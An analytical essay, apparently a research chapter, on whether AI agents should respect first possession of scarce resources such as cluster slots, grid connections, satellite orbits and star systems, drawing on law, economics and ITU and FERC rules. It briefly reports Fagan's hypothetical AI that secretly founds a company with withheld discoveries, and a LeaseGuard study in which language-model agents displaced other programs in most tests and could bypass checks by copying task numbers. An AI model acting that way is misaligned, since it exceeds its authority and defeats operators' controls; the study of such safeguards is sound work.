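The experiment would also need runs in which the same agents always arrive late, since the players in Rome could be holders in one round and not in the next. Researchers could then remove the penalty for losing a fight. A latecomer that still yielded would be giving up a risk-free, even chance of winning the slot, and incumbents could rely on it to yield until its developer changed the model.

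## Whether early AI systems or their developers would keep the advantage

A model update may change how agents treat incumbents, but it doesn't cancel the bookings incumbents already hold. If an agent holds a slot on a computing cluster when its developer retires the model, the slot passes to someone else. If it passes to the user or the developer, they may keep the advantage of having come first long after the early system is gone.

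### Who holds what an agent acquires

Four parties could claim the slot: the running copy that booked it, the model behind that copy, the user who set the task and the developer who trained the model. At present the first two cannot own anything. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains that American law puts humans at the top of every chain of ownership. A limited liability company can exist for a while without members, but Fagan is unsure whether it could lawfully do so for more than 90 days.

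Where an AI system can be traced to its maker, Fagan would apply the doctrine of accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of the thing it is most closely connected to, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. He imagines a company, Parent, whose AI system looks for gaps between existing patents. Told to make a profit, the system secretly sets up a second company and sells medical software based on discoveries it has withheld. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without instructions. Fagan would give everything to Parent, because the software would not exist without Parent's work and because Parent would invest less if it could not keep the results. He concedes that one of Hume's tests weighs against this result, since Hume thought the more separate and independent part of a compound thing might count for more.

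Parent both builds and runs its system, whereas a cluster slot usually involves a developer and a separate user. Fagan's argument about investment does not choose between them, because the slot depends on the work of both. A contract could settle the matter. The choice has large consequences once the user switches to another agent:

| Who owns the slot | What happens after the switch |
|---|---|
| The running copy | The slot falls vacant unless the copy can leave it to a successor |
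| The model | Other copies of the model keep the slot until the developer retires it |
| The user | The user assigns the slot to the new agent, even if it comes from a rival developer |
| The developer | The developer keeps the slot and can give it to another customer |

The last two rows apply as long as only people and companies can own things. A user who renews a slot for five years and changes models every six months will run ten models in it. The user benefits from the first model's early arrival for all five years, but that model's developer benefits only while the user remains a customer.

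The law could change. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes two ways to make agents accountable. One is to register each agent to a person or company that is responsible for everything it does, which would leave holdings where they are now. The other is to make agents legal persons with assets that a court could seize. An AI system could then be an incumbent in its own right, and lawmakers would have to decide whether an updated model is still the same owner. If so, the system could keep its slots indefinitely, as a company can.

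Some agents may have no traceable owner. If such an agent runs on a company's private server, Fagan would give it to the company. If it runs on a shared cloud service, he would give it to the first party to access its code and take control of it. Whoever captured an ownerless agent with fifty slots would presumably get the slots too, so one capture could transfer many early holdings at once.

### How domain names moved away from first possession

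Courts and legislators can also change the rule after people have claimed property under it. Internet domain names originally went to whoever registered them first. Speculators registered names that matched well-known trademarks and offered them for sale at high prices. Courts held that trademark rights extended to the internet, and in 1999 Congress confirmed this with a law against "cybersquatting".

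Fagan describes this as a move from first possession to accession, in which a domain name goes to the owner of the trademark it resembles. The connection between names and trademarks had always existed, but he argues that the rule changed because domain names had become much more valuable. He sees the same pattern in street parking, where quiet streets are open to whoever arrives first and crowded ones often require a resident's permit.

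The change was only partial, because the 1999 law targets registrations made in bad faith, so someone who was first to register an ordinary word can generally keep it. The law also did little for newcomers, since the speculators lost their names to trademark owners, many of whom had been in business long before the internet. Early AI agents that booked every slot on a cluster could similarly lose them to established companies with older claims, and a company founded the following year would still have no slots.

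### The case that early leaders will stay ahead

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to negotiate on people's behalf much faster than people could follow. They cite early experiments in which more capable assistants got better deals for their users, and warn that frequent negotiation could widen such differences.

Suppose a better assistant gets 51% of the value in every deal, and each deal is worth 4. It will be 0.8 ahead after ten deals and 80 ahead after a thousand, but its share will still be 51%. For the share to grow, the winner must use its earnings to improve its position, for example by paying for an even better agent.

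*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an early advantage could last. It distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. A company with many users can collect more data and use it to build better agents, which attract more users. A company that can afford many agents can try several approaches to a problem at once, although this helps much less when the agents are very similar. Firms that control cloud services, software platforms or payment systems can also decide which agents may use them, so even a very capable agent may be unable to book a slot because it has no access to the booking system.

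Companies might also grow larger than they do now. Hadfield and Koh point out that human firms are limited in size because people are hard to coordinate and motivate. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers may be able to design them not to shirk. Agents also produce training data as they work, and a firm can copy any resulting improvement to all its agents. Hadfield and Koh caution that a large firm does not necessarily have market power or use it to harm consumers.

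These advantages could help a company reach a slot first, but they would also help it win an auction for the slot, so none of them depends on agents respecting possession. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same budget to bid with, but acknowledge that more capable agents might still bid more effectively.

Sharp and colleagues do not treat entrenchment as inevitable. If capable agents become cheap and widely available, a start-up could do work that once required a large staff, and consumers could use agents to compare prices and spot deceptive offers. Sharp and colleagues expect broad access to basic agents but continuing inequality in the most valuable uses.

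### The case that their lead will erode

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that a capable model will not protect a company for long. The best capabilities spread quickly through paid services and through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They therefore advise most companies to rent a general-purpose model instead of training one.

They also expect agents to make it easier for customers to leave. A company may stay with a payroll provider mainly because moving years of records is tedious and risky. An agent could convert the records, test the new system and run both side by side until the new one worked. Personal agents could maintain accounts on several platforms and choose the best offer each time.

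In the computing example, an incumbent would then have no more at stake than a latecomer, since it could load its data elsewhere with almost no effort. A population that already followed first possession could keep doing so, but only because its members expected one another to.

Catalini and colleagues think some advantages will last. As AI makes work cheap to produce, people will need to know which work to trust. Companies that have long kept records of errors, disputes and near misses can check new work more cheaply, and those with enough capital can promise to pay if something goes wrong. For example, a new marketplace might have 100,000 listings, of which 5% are verifiably genuine, while an older one has 10,000, of which 90% are. The new one has ten times as many listings, but only 5,000 are verifiably genuine, compared with 9,000 on the older one.

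AI developers could therefore lose their lead to older companies. Catalini and colleagues expect banks, insurers and other regulated businesses to benefit, because they have decades of records and will be able to modernise their software cheaply. As with domain names, the advantage in a new market may pass to those who were early in an existing market.

Catalini and colleagues consider shared expectations the most secure advantages. Anyone can copy Bitcoin's code and start a rival currency, but people will not automatically treat the copy's ledger as the one that counts. By the same reasoning, a first-possession convention could survive even if no developer kept a technical lead. Catalini and colleagues derive most of their conclusions from an economic model, so their work is better evidence of which advantages are vulnerable than of how soon those advantages will disappear.

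### What a gap of a few months means

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones gives some idea of how quickly capability spreads. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. On its capabilities index, that is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It also found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, so open models had not been catching up steadily.

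These figures support the erosion argument for individual models. A company that relies on having the best model will face a free equivalent within a year, perhaps within months. But if the gap never closes, the leading group stays ahead even though none of its models does. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a further edge by training directly on feedback from their users. Another Interconnects article describes open models as perpetually catching up because closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

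How much a lead of a few months matters depends on what the leader can take in that time. Suppose the cluster's operator hands out ten new slots a month, and for three months only the leader's agents are good enough to win them. If bookings renew indefinitely and latecomers respect possession, the leader will still have those 30 slots years after its rivals have caught up. If bookings expire after a week, the leader will lose the slots within a week of its rivals catching up, except any it wins again in open competition.

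This suggests a way to tell possession apart from other advantages. If the operator cancelled every booking and let everyone compete again, whatever the early mover failed to win back must have depended on possession. Something like this happened every minute on Arbitrum, where the same few firms kept winning the express lane, so their advantage must have come from elsewhere. The main possibilities are these:

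| Advantage | What it rests on | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A booking that renews every day | Possession | An expiry date or a new rule |
| A better model | Skill | A rival model that is just as good |
| Records of what users accept and reject | Data | Rivals getting similar records |
| Money to run more agents | Scale | Cheaper computing, or little benefit from extra agents |

A developer may win 30 slots through skill, and lock-in begins if it keeps them through possession after the difference in skill has disappeared.

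### Queuing for electricity

AI developers already compete for one such holding, a connection to the electricity grid. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so its owner must apply to a utility or grid operator before connecting it. Engineers then study whether the existing lines and substations can carry the extra load and, if not, what to build. In crowded areas, applicants may wait years. A connected data centre can normally keep its capacity for as long as it meets the terms, so a connection is more like a permanent slot than a one-hour booking.

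Many American grid operators used to study power plants' connection requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a line can take another 500 megawatts. The first applicant wants 300, and the next two want 200 each. The first two fit, but the third learns that it must pay for a $60 million upgrade. If the first applicant then withdraws, the other two need only 400, and the upgrade is unnecessary. Unless the third applicant has already given up, the engineers have to repeat its study.

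This system encouraged speculative requests. If filing costs $100,000 and an early place in the queue is worth $10 million to a project that goes ahead, it pays to file for any project with more than a 1% chance of going ahead. Developers can also request connections in several places for a project they will build only once. If five developers each do this in five places, the queues will contain 25 requests, but at most five projects will be built.

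In 2023, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, issued Order No. 2023, which changed the system for power plants to one it calls "first-ready, first-served". Grid operators must now gather the requests that arrive during a set period and study them together with equal priority, so arriving a day before another applicant in the same group no longer helps. Earlier groups still come before later ones. Applicants must also show that they control the land, pay larger deposits and, in many cases, pay a penalty if they withdraw. In the example, a $1 million withdrawal penalty would make filing profitable only for projects with more than a 10% chance of going ahead.

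Order No. 2023 does not cover data centres, which consume electricity instead of supplying it. FERC had found that the major grid operators' rules for large consumers appeared inadequate for data centres, and on 18 June 2026 it told the operators to defend or fix them. Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would impose its own solutions if they failed (Howland 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). FERC did not go as far as the Trump administration had wanted (Sorg and Paullin 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*).

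PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, had planned to cut power to large consumers that did not have matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on states' powers and appeared discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). In November, PJM proposed to study requests from large consumers and power plants together in a single one-year review. *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and making costs clearer.

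A latecomer could benefit from such rules. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, Savalia (2026) predicts that customers who are ready to adjust their demand will get power faster. Suppose a data centre agrees to shut down for the 1% of hours when the grid is under most strain. Over ten years it would lose about five weeks of operation, much less than it would gain by connecting a year earlier.

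However, the richest developers can most easily pay deposits, build power plants and move work to other sites when the grid is short of power. They could therefore stay ahead under the new rules through scale instead of an early place in the queue. The proposals also deal mainly with new requests, so companies that already have connections would generally keep them. For example, Bitcoin miners that connected before the AI boom have leased their sites to AI companies, so they still profit from having been early even though the mining that justified the connections has stopped.

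### Unclaimed resources in space

Utilities can eventually build more lines for latecomers, but some resources, such as the Sun, can't be duplicated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years. It lists races to grab resources beyond Earth among the challenges this could bring, and warns that some decisions made in such a period would be hard to reverse.

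The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. A company or country that captured a thousandth of the Sun's light would have roughly two million times as much solar energy as reaches the Earth. It could use some of that energy to build more collectors, so even a short head start could matter a great deal. Suppose two developers' machines in space double in number every year, and one developer starts three months before the other. By the time nothing is left to claim, the developer that started first will have 54% of the total. If the machines double every month instead, it will have 89%.

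Existing law only partly addresses this. Satellite orbits have their own allocation rules. The main text for everything else is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It forbids countries to appropriate territory in space but does not clearly settle who owns material that a company extracts. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own what they take from an asteroid, but not the asteroid itself. In Lueck's terms, this is a right to a flow and not to the stock. The distinction may make little practical difference if one company's equipment occupies the only good site.

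Claims to other stars could last longest. A latecomer would arrive after years of travel with only what it had brought, while the incumbent might be able to defend itself with the resources of an entire star. The latecomer would then yield because it could not win, whatever convention the two followed. The star might shine for billions more years, and no new stars would become available nearby.

The first probe launched would not necessarily be the first to arrive. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest star. A second probe that left 50 years later at twice the speed would arrive 160 years before the first. Today's leading developers might therefore gain nothing from an early launch, and they might no longer exist when any probe arrived.

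On the cluster, a user can keep a slot through many changes of model, but an AI system in charge of a distant probe could outlast both its user and its developer. Even if its owner on Earth still existed, a message to the nearest star and the reply would take more than eight years, so the system would decide for itself whether to give way to a newcomer.

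## How fairer conventions could be designed and chosen

Developers can agree on rules before their agents meet, and they could choose something other than first possession. Agents in a computing cluster also have an operator to ask, though a probe near another star might not. The rule has to prevent fights, which would waste the value it is supposed to divide. Agents must be able to check whose slot it is under the rule, because if two agents disagree, both will fight. The rule should give latecomers a fair chance without removing the holder's reasons to invest. It also has to resist false identities, since one user can pose as several by opening more accounts.

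### One slot for 100 rounds

Suppose a slot is worth 4 per round for 100 rounds, and the loser of a fight still loses 10. One agent has the slot to itself for the first 20 rounds and earns 80. Then a latecomer arrives, and both want the slot for the remaining 80 rounds. Their totals depend on the rule from then on:

| Rule from round 21 | Incumbent's total | Latecomer's total | Lost in fights |
|---|---|---|---|
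| Permanent possession | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Unregulated fighting | 176 | 96 | 128 |
| Alternation | 240 | 160 | 0 |
| One-round leases assigned by lot | 240 on average | 160 on average | 0 |

With unregulated fighting, each agent again averages 1.2 per round, so the latecomer does better under wasteful fighting than under permanent possession. Both agents do better under alternation than under fighting. Alternation gives each agent half of the 320 it could get by holding the slot throughout, which is also the Kalai-Smorodinsky division.

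Alternation can be self-enforcing in the same way as first possession, except that agents go by whose turn it is instead of who booked first. Turns are also easy to check, for example when one agent has the odd rounds and the other has the even ones.

A lottery needs a draw that neither side can rig. Each agent could submit a sealed number. Both would then open their numbers, and the incumbent would get the slot if the sum was even. An agent that refused to open its number would forfeit the round. The latecomer would then have a 50% chance of getting the slot each round, far above the vacancy rate of about 5% below which it did better by fighting.

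False identities are a problem for both rules. If the cluster gives each account a turn and the latecomer opens three accounts, the latecomer gets three of the four turns, or 240 instead of 160. The incumbent would soon open more accounts too. The operator could prevent this by giving turns to verified users, or by charging more for an account than an extra turn is worth. Under permanent possession, extra accounts help an agent win the initial race but don't help it once somebody holds the slot.

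### How long each turn should last

The table leaves out the work each new holder does to load its data. If the holder loses 1 each time, one-round turns reduce the latecomer's total from 160 to 120. With ten-round turns, the latecomer loads its data only four times and gets 156.

Longer leases also make a lottery riskier. If the agents draw lots for eight leases of ten rounds each, the latecomer has a 0.4% chance of winning none of them. If they draw once for all 80 rounds, it has a 50% chance of getting nothing, although its average is still 160.

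Short tenure does more damage when holders could improve the slot. Suppose an agent must give up 12 units of payoff to make an improvement that raises the slot's value by 1 per round for whoever holds it. Over 80 rounds the improvement adds 80, so a permanent holder would make it. If ten agents share the slot equally, each holds it for only 8 rounds, and none would give up 12 to gain 8. With two agents, each would gain 40, but each would prefer that the other make the improvement.

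The operator could make each new holder reimburse its predecessor for the unused share of an improvement's cost. An agent that pays 12 and leaves after 10 of the 80 rounds would get 10.5 back. This restores the incentive to invest as long as the operator can verify what the improvement cost and that later holders want it. Otherwise, an agent could bill its successor for work that benefited only itself.

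### Letting the holder stay, on conditions

An operator can avoid many of these handovers by leaving the slot with its holder and attaching conditions. The simplest condition is that the holder must use the slot or lose it, as with the driftwood piles on the Yorkshire coast. Suppose the incumbent runs out of jobs after round 50 but keeps the booking in case more arrive. If unused bookings lapse, the latecomer gets the slot for the last 50 rounds and earns 200. The latecomer still gets nothing if the incumbent has work for all 100 rounds.

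The incumbent can also pretend to be busy by running a dummy job. If the job uses 0.5 worth of electricity per round, holding the slot through 50 idle rounds costs 25. The incumbent will do this if it expects to sell the slot later for more than 25. The operator can see that a processor is running but not whether anybody wants the result.

Another option is to auction the slot each round and split the revenue equally between the two agents, so that the winner in effect pays the loser to give way. If both value the slot at 4 and the winner pays the second-highest bid, the price is 4 and each gets 2 back. The latecomer therefore gains 2 per round, or 160 in total, whether it wins or loses. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for two assistants that want the same holiday accommodation, in which the one that yields receives virtual currency to spend on requests its user cares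 about more.

An auction works better than alternation if the agents value the slot differently. If the slot is worth 6 to the incumbent and 4 to the latecomer, the incumbent wins every round and pays 4, which the two agents split equally. The incumbent therefore gains 4 per round and the latecomer gains 2. Under alternation, the latecomer would also average 2, but the incumbent would average only 3.

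But as on Arbitrum, the revenue depends on somebody bidding against the incumbent. If the latecomer has no money, the incumbent wins at a price of zero and there is nothing to divide. Sharing the revenue also distorts the bids, because the loser gets half of what the winner pays. A latecomer that expects the incumbent to bid 6 could bid 5.5 for a slot it values at 4, and collect 2.75 instead of the 2 it would get by bidding 4. If the operator divides the revenue by account, an agent can increase its share here too by opening extra accounts.

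The economist Arnold Harberger proposed a different approach for property taxes in the 1960s. The holder names a price, pays a charge in proportion to it, and must sell to anyone who offers that price. Holders can reduce the charge by naming a lower price, but then they are more likely to lose the slot.

Suppose the incumbent values the next round at 4, and a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8. With no charge, the incumbent does best to ask for 6, so a buyer who values the round at 5 won't buy it, even though that buyer values it more than the incumbent does. With a charge of 50%, the incumbent does best to ask for 4, its true value. With a charge of 75%, it does best to ask for 3, and may sell to a buyer who values the round less than it does.

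In the 100-round example, where both agents value the slot at 4, a 50% charge paid to the latecomer would again give it 2 per round, or 160 over 80 rounds. But the charge discourages investment. A holder that raises the slot's value from 4 to 5 pays 2.5 instead of 2, so it keeps only half of the gain. Over those 80 rounds, the improvement is worth making for the holder only if it costs less than 40, although the two agents together would benefit at any cost below 80. The holder might also lose the slot halfway through a job.

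Finally, the operator could reserve every second round for later arrivals. This guarantees the latecomer 160 but wastes 40 before it arrives, or 200 if it never arrives. The operator could reduce the waste by lending the incumbent the reserved rounds until the latecomer arrives, but the incumbent might build its plans around them and resist giving them back.

### Measuring whether agents take turns

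An operator that wants agents to alternate needs a way to tell whether they do. A common measure of fairness divides the least successful agent's wins by the most successful agent's wins. A single agent with no wins reduces this ratio to zero, so researchers may count only agents with at least one win. Two agents that take turns winning and shut out eight others would then get a perfect score of 1.

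*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures that take the order of wins into account. They compare results with perfect alternation, in which each of n agents wins exactly once in every run of n consecutive contests. The main measure is calculated over every such run and is lower when few agents win or several arrive at once. If x of the n agents alternate perfectly and the rest never win, the score is (x/n)². For example, if two agents alternate perfectly and shut out eight others, the score is 0.04.

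For the two agents on the cluster from round 21 onwards, permanent possession scores 0.25 on the measure and alternating every round scores 1. A lottery in every round averages about 0.63, because the same agent often wins twice in a row. Alternating in ten-round turns scores only about 0.32, even though it divides the slot equally and avoids most handovers. For the score to reflect that equal division, an operator would have to count each ten-round turn as one contest.

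Papadopoulos and colleagues tested simple learning programs, not language models, in a game where an agent earned most by reaching a resource alone. Agents earned much less if several arrived together, and nothing if all of them did. Five agents scored 0.96 out of 1 on a conventional measure of how evenly they shared the rewards, but their score for taking turns was 74% lower than that of agents moving at random. Ten agents did about as well as a group in which 2.19 of them took turns perfectly and the rest never won.

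Papadopoulos and colleagues think the programs failed partly because giving way brings no reward until the agent's next turn, which may be many contests later. The programs also could not communicate and could remember at most who had won the previous contest. More capable agents might do better, but the result gives operators a reason to assign turns instead of waiting for agents to learn to take them.

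### Leases that protect the incumbent

Software can also enforce a rule directly. In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that stops language-model agents from displacing other programs. It records each protected resource, such as a file, a network port or a share of memory, as a renewable lease. The lease states who holds the resource, when the lease expires and how to check that the holder is still working properly. Before an agent acts, the system checks whether the action would harm a holder that is working properly. It can then allow, limit, delay or refuse the action, or suggest an alternative. An agent can still displace the holder if it has special permission, which works only once and only for that resource.

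Zhu and colleagues tested two small models on 60 invented conflicts. Without protection, the models displaced the incumbent in 83% and 92% of cases. Prompting them to preserve existing work lowered the average rate only to 73%, while LeaseGuard lowered it to zero. The incumbent survived and the model finished its task in 22% of cases with the prompt and 92% with LeaseGuard. A simple ban on dangerous operations also protected every incumbent, but the models then finished only 15% and 7% of their tasks.

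These models showed no strong habit of respecting possession. But the incumbents in the test could not fight back, so displacing them carried no risk, and the models had to choose from a fixed list of operations. Larger models might behave differently.

LeaseGuard helped newcomers mainly by finding them something else to use, such as a different port or a temporary copy of a file. Agents tried an alternative in 81 cases and finished their task in 73 of them. Time on a cluster that can run only one job has no such substitute. The incumbent can keep the cluster for as long as it stays healthy and renews the lease, so the latecomer in the 100-round example would get nothing. An operator could limit each lease to ten rounds and assign each new lease by lottery. The same checks would then protect the latecomer during its own lease.

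An early version of LeaseGuard identified a holder by its task number alone, so another agent could displace the holder by copying that number. The revised version also checks who owns the task. A healthy holder that misses a renewal can still lose its resource. Zhu and colleagues' protection also works only if every action passes through the system, so an agent with direct access to the machine could bypass it.

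### Satellite orbits and frequencies

Governments have already tried several of these rules in space. Satellites that use the same frequencies in nearby positions can interfere with each other, so the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, keeps a register of who may use which frequencies and orbits. The ITU's constitution describes them as "limited natural resources" that members should use in a way that allows countries equitable access.

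*Orbit/Spectrum International Regulatory Framework* (Henri, 2014) describes two ways of allocating satellite orbits and radio frequencies. Many frequency bands are allocated first come, first served, and countries that file plans later must negotiate with those that filed earlier to avoid interference. In other bands, a plan sets capacity aside for every country, including those that cannot use it yet.

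First-come filing lets countries and companies with satellites ready to launch get started, but it also encourages them to claim capacity they may never use. The industry calls these claims "paper satellites". Until 2019, a company could keep its claim for a whole constellation by launching one satellite within seven years and operating it for 90 days, according to SpaceNews. A later entrant could therefore have lower priority than thousands of satellites that had not been launched.

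ITU members agreed in 2019 to add use-it-or-lose-it deadlines for deployment. A company must now launch 10% of its constellation within nine years of filing, half within twelve and all within fourteen. If it falls behind, it loses rights in proportion to what it has not launched. *A Milestone Approach for NGSO Systems* (Zhang, 2022) explains that a single satellite still brings a filing for thousands into use, and the later deadlines then apply. In 2025, the ITU's list included several constellations of 882 or 1,584 satellites that apparently had only one or two in orbit.

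The deadlines help later entrants only after a long wait. In 2026, China filed for 244,000 satellites, although it had fewer than 2,000 in orbit. Forrester (2026), in *China files for 244,000 satellites with ITU*, notes that anyone else who wants the same orbits and frequencies must now coordinate with this filing, even if China launches nothing. To meet the first deadline, China would have to launch 24,400 satellites within nine years. If it launches fewer, it will lose part of its claim, but it will keep its place in the queue until then. Because a shortfall only shrinks a claim, applicants also have little reason to ask for less than they might use.

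The planned satellite bands work like rounds reserved for later arrivals. In *Effective space plans for satellite connectivity and broadcasting*, Foggia and Mendas trace them to a 1977 conference that gave each country outside the Americas ten television channels for its own territory. Countries in the Americas received theirs in 1983. A second plan in 1988 gave every country an orbital position and frequencies for other communications.

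The television plan did not protect its beneficiaries well. After a revision in 2000, other operators added more and more networks in the same bands. They relied increasingly on "implicit agreement", under which a country that does not object in time counts as having consented. ITU (2023) reports that most countries' assignments in Europe, Africa, Asia and the Pacific deteriorated as a result. The lowest protection margin for Uganda's broadcasts fell from 3.6 decibels to −22.3, which means nearly 400 times as much interference relative to the signal. Luxembourg had registered 14 of the added networks, and no country in sub-Saharan Africa had registered any.

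In 2019, ITU members let 55 countries with poor assignments apply for new ones, and 41 of them had succeeded by 2023. They also changed the rule on consent that year, so that anyone who would cause more than a small deterioration now needs explicit agreement. Two countries, South Sudan and Montenegro, had no assignment in the television plan for these regions because they became independent after the revision in 2000. South Sudan obtained its first assignments through the 2019 procedure, while ITU would advise Montenegro to apply in the ordinary way.

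The 1988 plan has held up better. Most of its reserved positions still have adequate protection from interference, but few countries seem to use them. ITU's 2023 table for the lower-frequency bands marks only the reservations of Bulgaria, France (including several overseas territories), Israel and Romania as converted into working assignments, although Foggia and Mendas, who work for the satellite operator Eutelsat, write that many countries have converted theirs.

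A country with a reservation still has to pay for a satellite, and its own market may be too small to justify one. Foggia and Mendas say that new projects in the television bands became viable with digital technology and satellites serving several countries at once. The plans therefore preserved a place for countries that were not ready in 1977 or 1988, which first-come filing would not have done, but a reservation alone was often not enough to get a satellite built.

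### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be first

Agents would find it easier to agree on a fair rule if they did not know whether they would be incumbents or latecomers. The economist John Harsanyi suggested in the 1950s that people should judge social arrangements as if they had an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. They would then choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare.

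In the 100-round example, an agent that is equally likely to come first or second expects a payoff of 200 under permanent possession, 200 under alternation and 136 under unregulated fighting. If these figures measure welfare directly, Harsanyi's test rules out fighting but ranks the other two equally. If each handover loses 1, permanent possession comes out slightly ahead. Alternation is better if extra payoff matters less to an agent that already has a lot. For example, if welfare is the square root of the payoff, it averages 10 under permanent possession and about 14 under alternation.

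The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), also imagined people choosing behind a "veil of ignorance", but he did not let them assume equal chances. He argued that they would protect themselves against the worst position. The worst-placed agent gets 0 under permanent possession, 96 under fighting and 160 under alternation. On this test alternation wins clearly, and permanent possession comes out worse than fighting. (Rawls intended his principles for the basic institutions of a society, not for dividing a single resource.)

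The game theorist Ken Binmore added that people must still want to keep the agreement after they learn their positions. He argued that they would end up near Harsanyi's answer if an outside authority could enforce the agreement. Without such an authority, whoever had done badly could ask to start again, which would push them towards equal gains. Alternation meets Binmore's condition in the hawk-dove game because neither side gains by fighting out of turn.

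Developers usually know more than this about whether their agent will be first. If a developer puts that probability at r, it expects 400r under permanent possession and 160 + 80r under alternation, so it prefers alternation only if r is below one half. With a 60% chance of being first, for example, it expects 240 under permanent possession and 208 under alternation. The best time to agree is therefore before anyone has a clear lead, perhaps before the cluster exists.

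The agents with the most to gain from an early agreement may not exist yet. When the International Telecommunication Union drew up its plans for satellite orbits, countries without satellites were already members, but South Sudan did not yet exist. Someone would have to represent future agents, or the agreement would have to reserve a share for parties nobody had anticipated.

### Defaults, votes and committed minorities

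A cluster's operator can introduce ten-round leases without unanimous agreement by announcing them before the cluster opens. The first agents will then arrive expecting to hold a slot for ten rounds, so none will have a permanent booking to lose. Since alternation enforces itself once everyone expects it, an announcement that agents believe may be enough to establish it. But the operator might prefer a rule that suits its largest customers, or its own agents if it has any. A default also has less influence where agents from several developers meet without a common operator.

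Agents could also vote on conventions. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated groups of language-model agents that fished from a shared lake. In the full version, each agent proposed a rule every round, and the group voted on the proposals. Agents could also see how well others were doing, imitate them, and give up some of their own resources to punish them. A run ended when the fish ran out, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

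The researchers then removed voting, imitation or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, those with imitation alone lasted 18, and those with voting alone lasted 27. Voting helped most when the agents began with selfish instructions, and those groups lasted 38 rounds. Voting alone did not help groups running on GPT-4o, which lasted only 17 rounds, compared with 32 for the other two models tested.

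All the fishers were in the same position, so this is better evidence that voting can coordinate agents than that it would produce a fair rule on possession. Suppose ten agents want three slots, which three of them hold permanently. The seven latecomers could outvote the holders and introduce equal turns, giving everyone 1.2 per round. If an eleventh agent then arrived, admitting it would reduce each share to about 1.09. The ten could vote to keep it out, as the three would have done to the seven.

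The outcome of a vote also depends on who can vote. If every agent has a vote, a user can win by running more copies of their agent. One vote per verified user would prevent this, but users whose agents run on the same model might still make similar choices. Gupta and colleagues found that the rules agents favoured differed more between models than between groups with altruistic and selfish starting instructions.

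Without an operator or a vote, a committed minority could try to establish turn-taking by insisting on it. Its members would fight for the slot on their own turn, even against an incumbent, and yield it on the other agent's turn, even if they already held it. As with other challenges to first possession at these payoffs, incumbents do better to give way only when more than 40% of latecomers insist, and the tipping points from naming games don't apply.

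A small group of latecomers has a better chance of getting turns if incumbents can recognise its members. Suppose only 10% of latecomers insist on turns, but all of them come from one developer and carry its name. Incumbents can then learn to give way only to that developer's agents, which gets the group its turns but doesn't establish a fairer rule for other latecomers.

### When incumbents would accept reform

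Once the first agent holds the slot, its position is settled, and from round 21 onwards it expects 320 under permanent possession but 160 under alternation. Fully compensating it for agreeing to alternate would take 160, which is all the latecomer stands to gain, so the latecomer can't secure its consent and still come out ahead.

An incumbent loses more from a switch to equal division as its holdings grow. When two agents divide the slots equally, an incumbent that held two of three loses half a slot, while one that held 200 of 300 loses 50. By then it may also have borrowed money or hired staff on the assumption that it would keep the slots.

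An incumbent may still agree to alternate if it doubts that latecomers will keep yielding. If they stop and unregulated fighting follows for the rest of the game, the incumbent gets 96 instead of 320. It does better to accept alternation if it thinks the chance of such fighting is above about 71%. If it might instead lose the slot entirely, for example because the operator threatens to cancel its booking, a chance above 50% is enough. Once fighting has broken out, alternation raises each agent's expected payoff for the remaining 80 rounds from 96 to 160.

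Incumbents may also want slots that others hold. If everyone takes turns, an agent has each slot it wants half the time. An agent that now holds less than half of the slots it wants would gain from a general reform, even if it would refuse to share any single slot it holds. A developer that came first in one market and late in several others might support taking turns in all of them.

Reform is also easier to accept if it starts later. Suppose the incumbent values each future round 5% less than the one before. Alternation from round 21 would feel like a loss of about 39, but alternation from round 61 would feel like a loss of only about 4.5. An equally impatient latecomer that is already waiting would gain just as little from the later start. Agents that arrived after round 60 could take turns as soon as they arrived.
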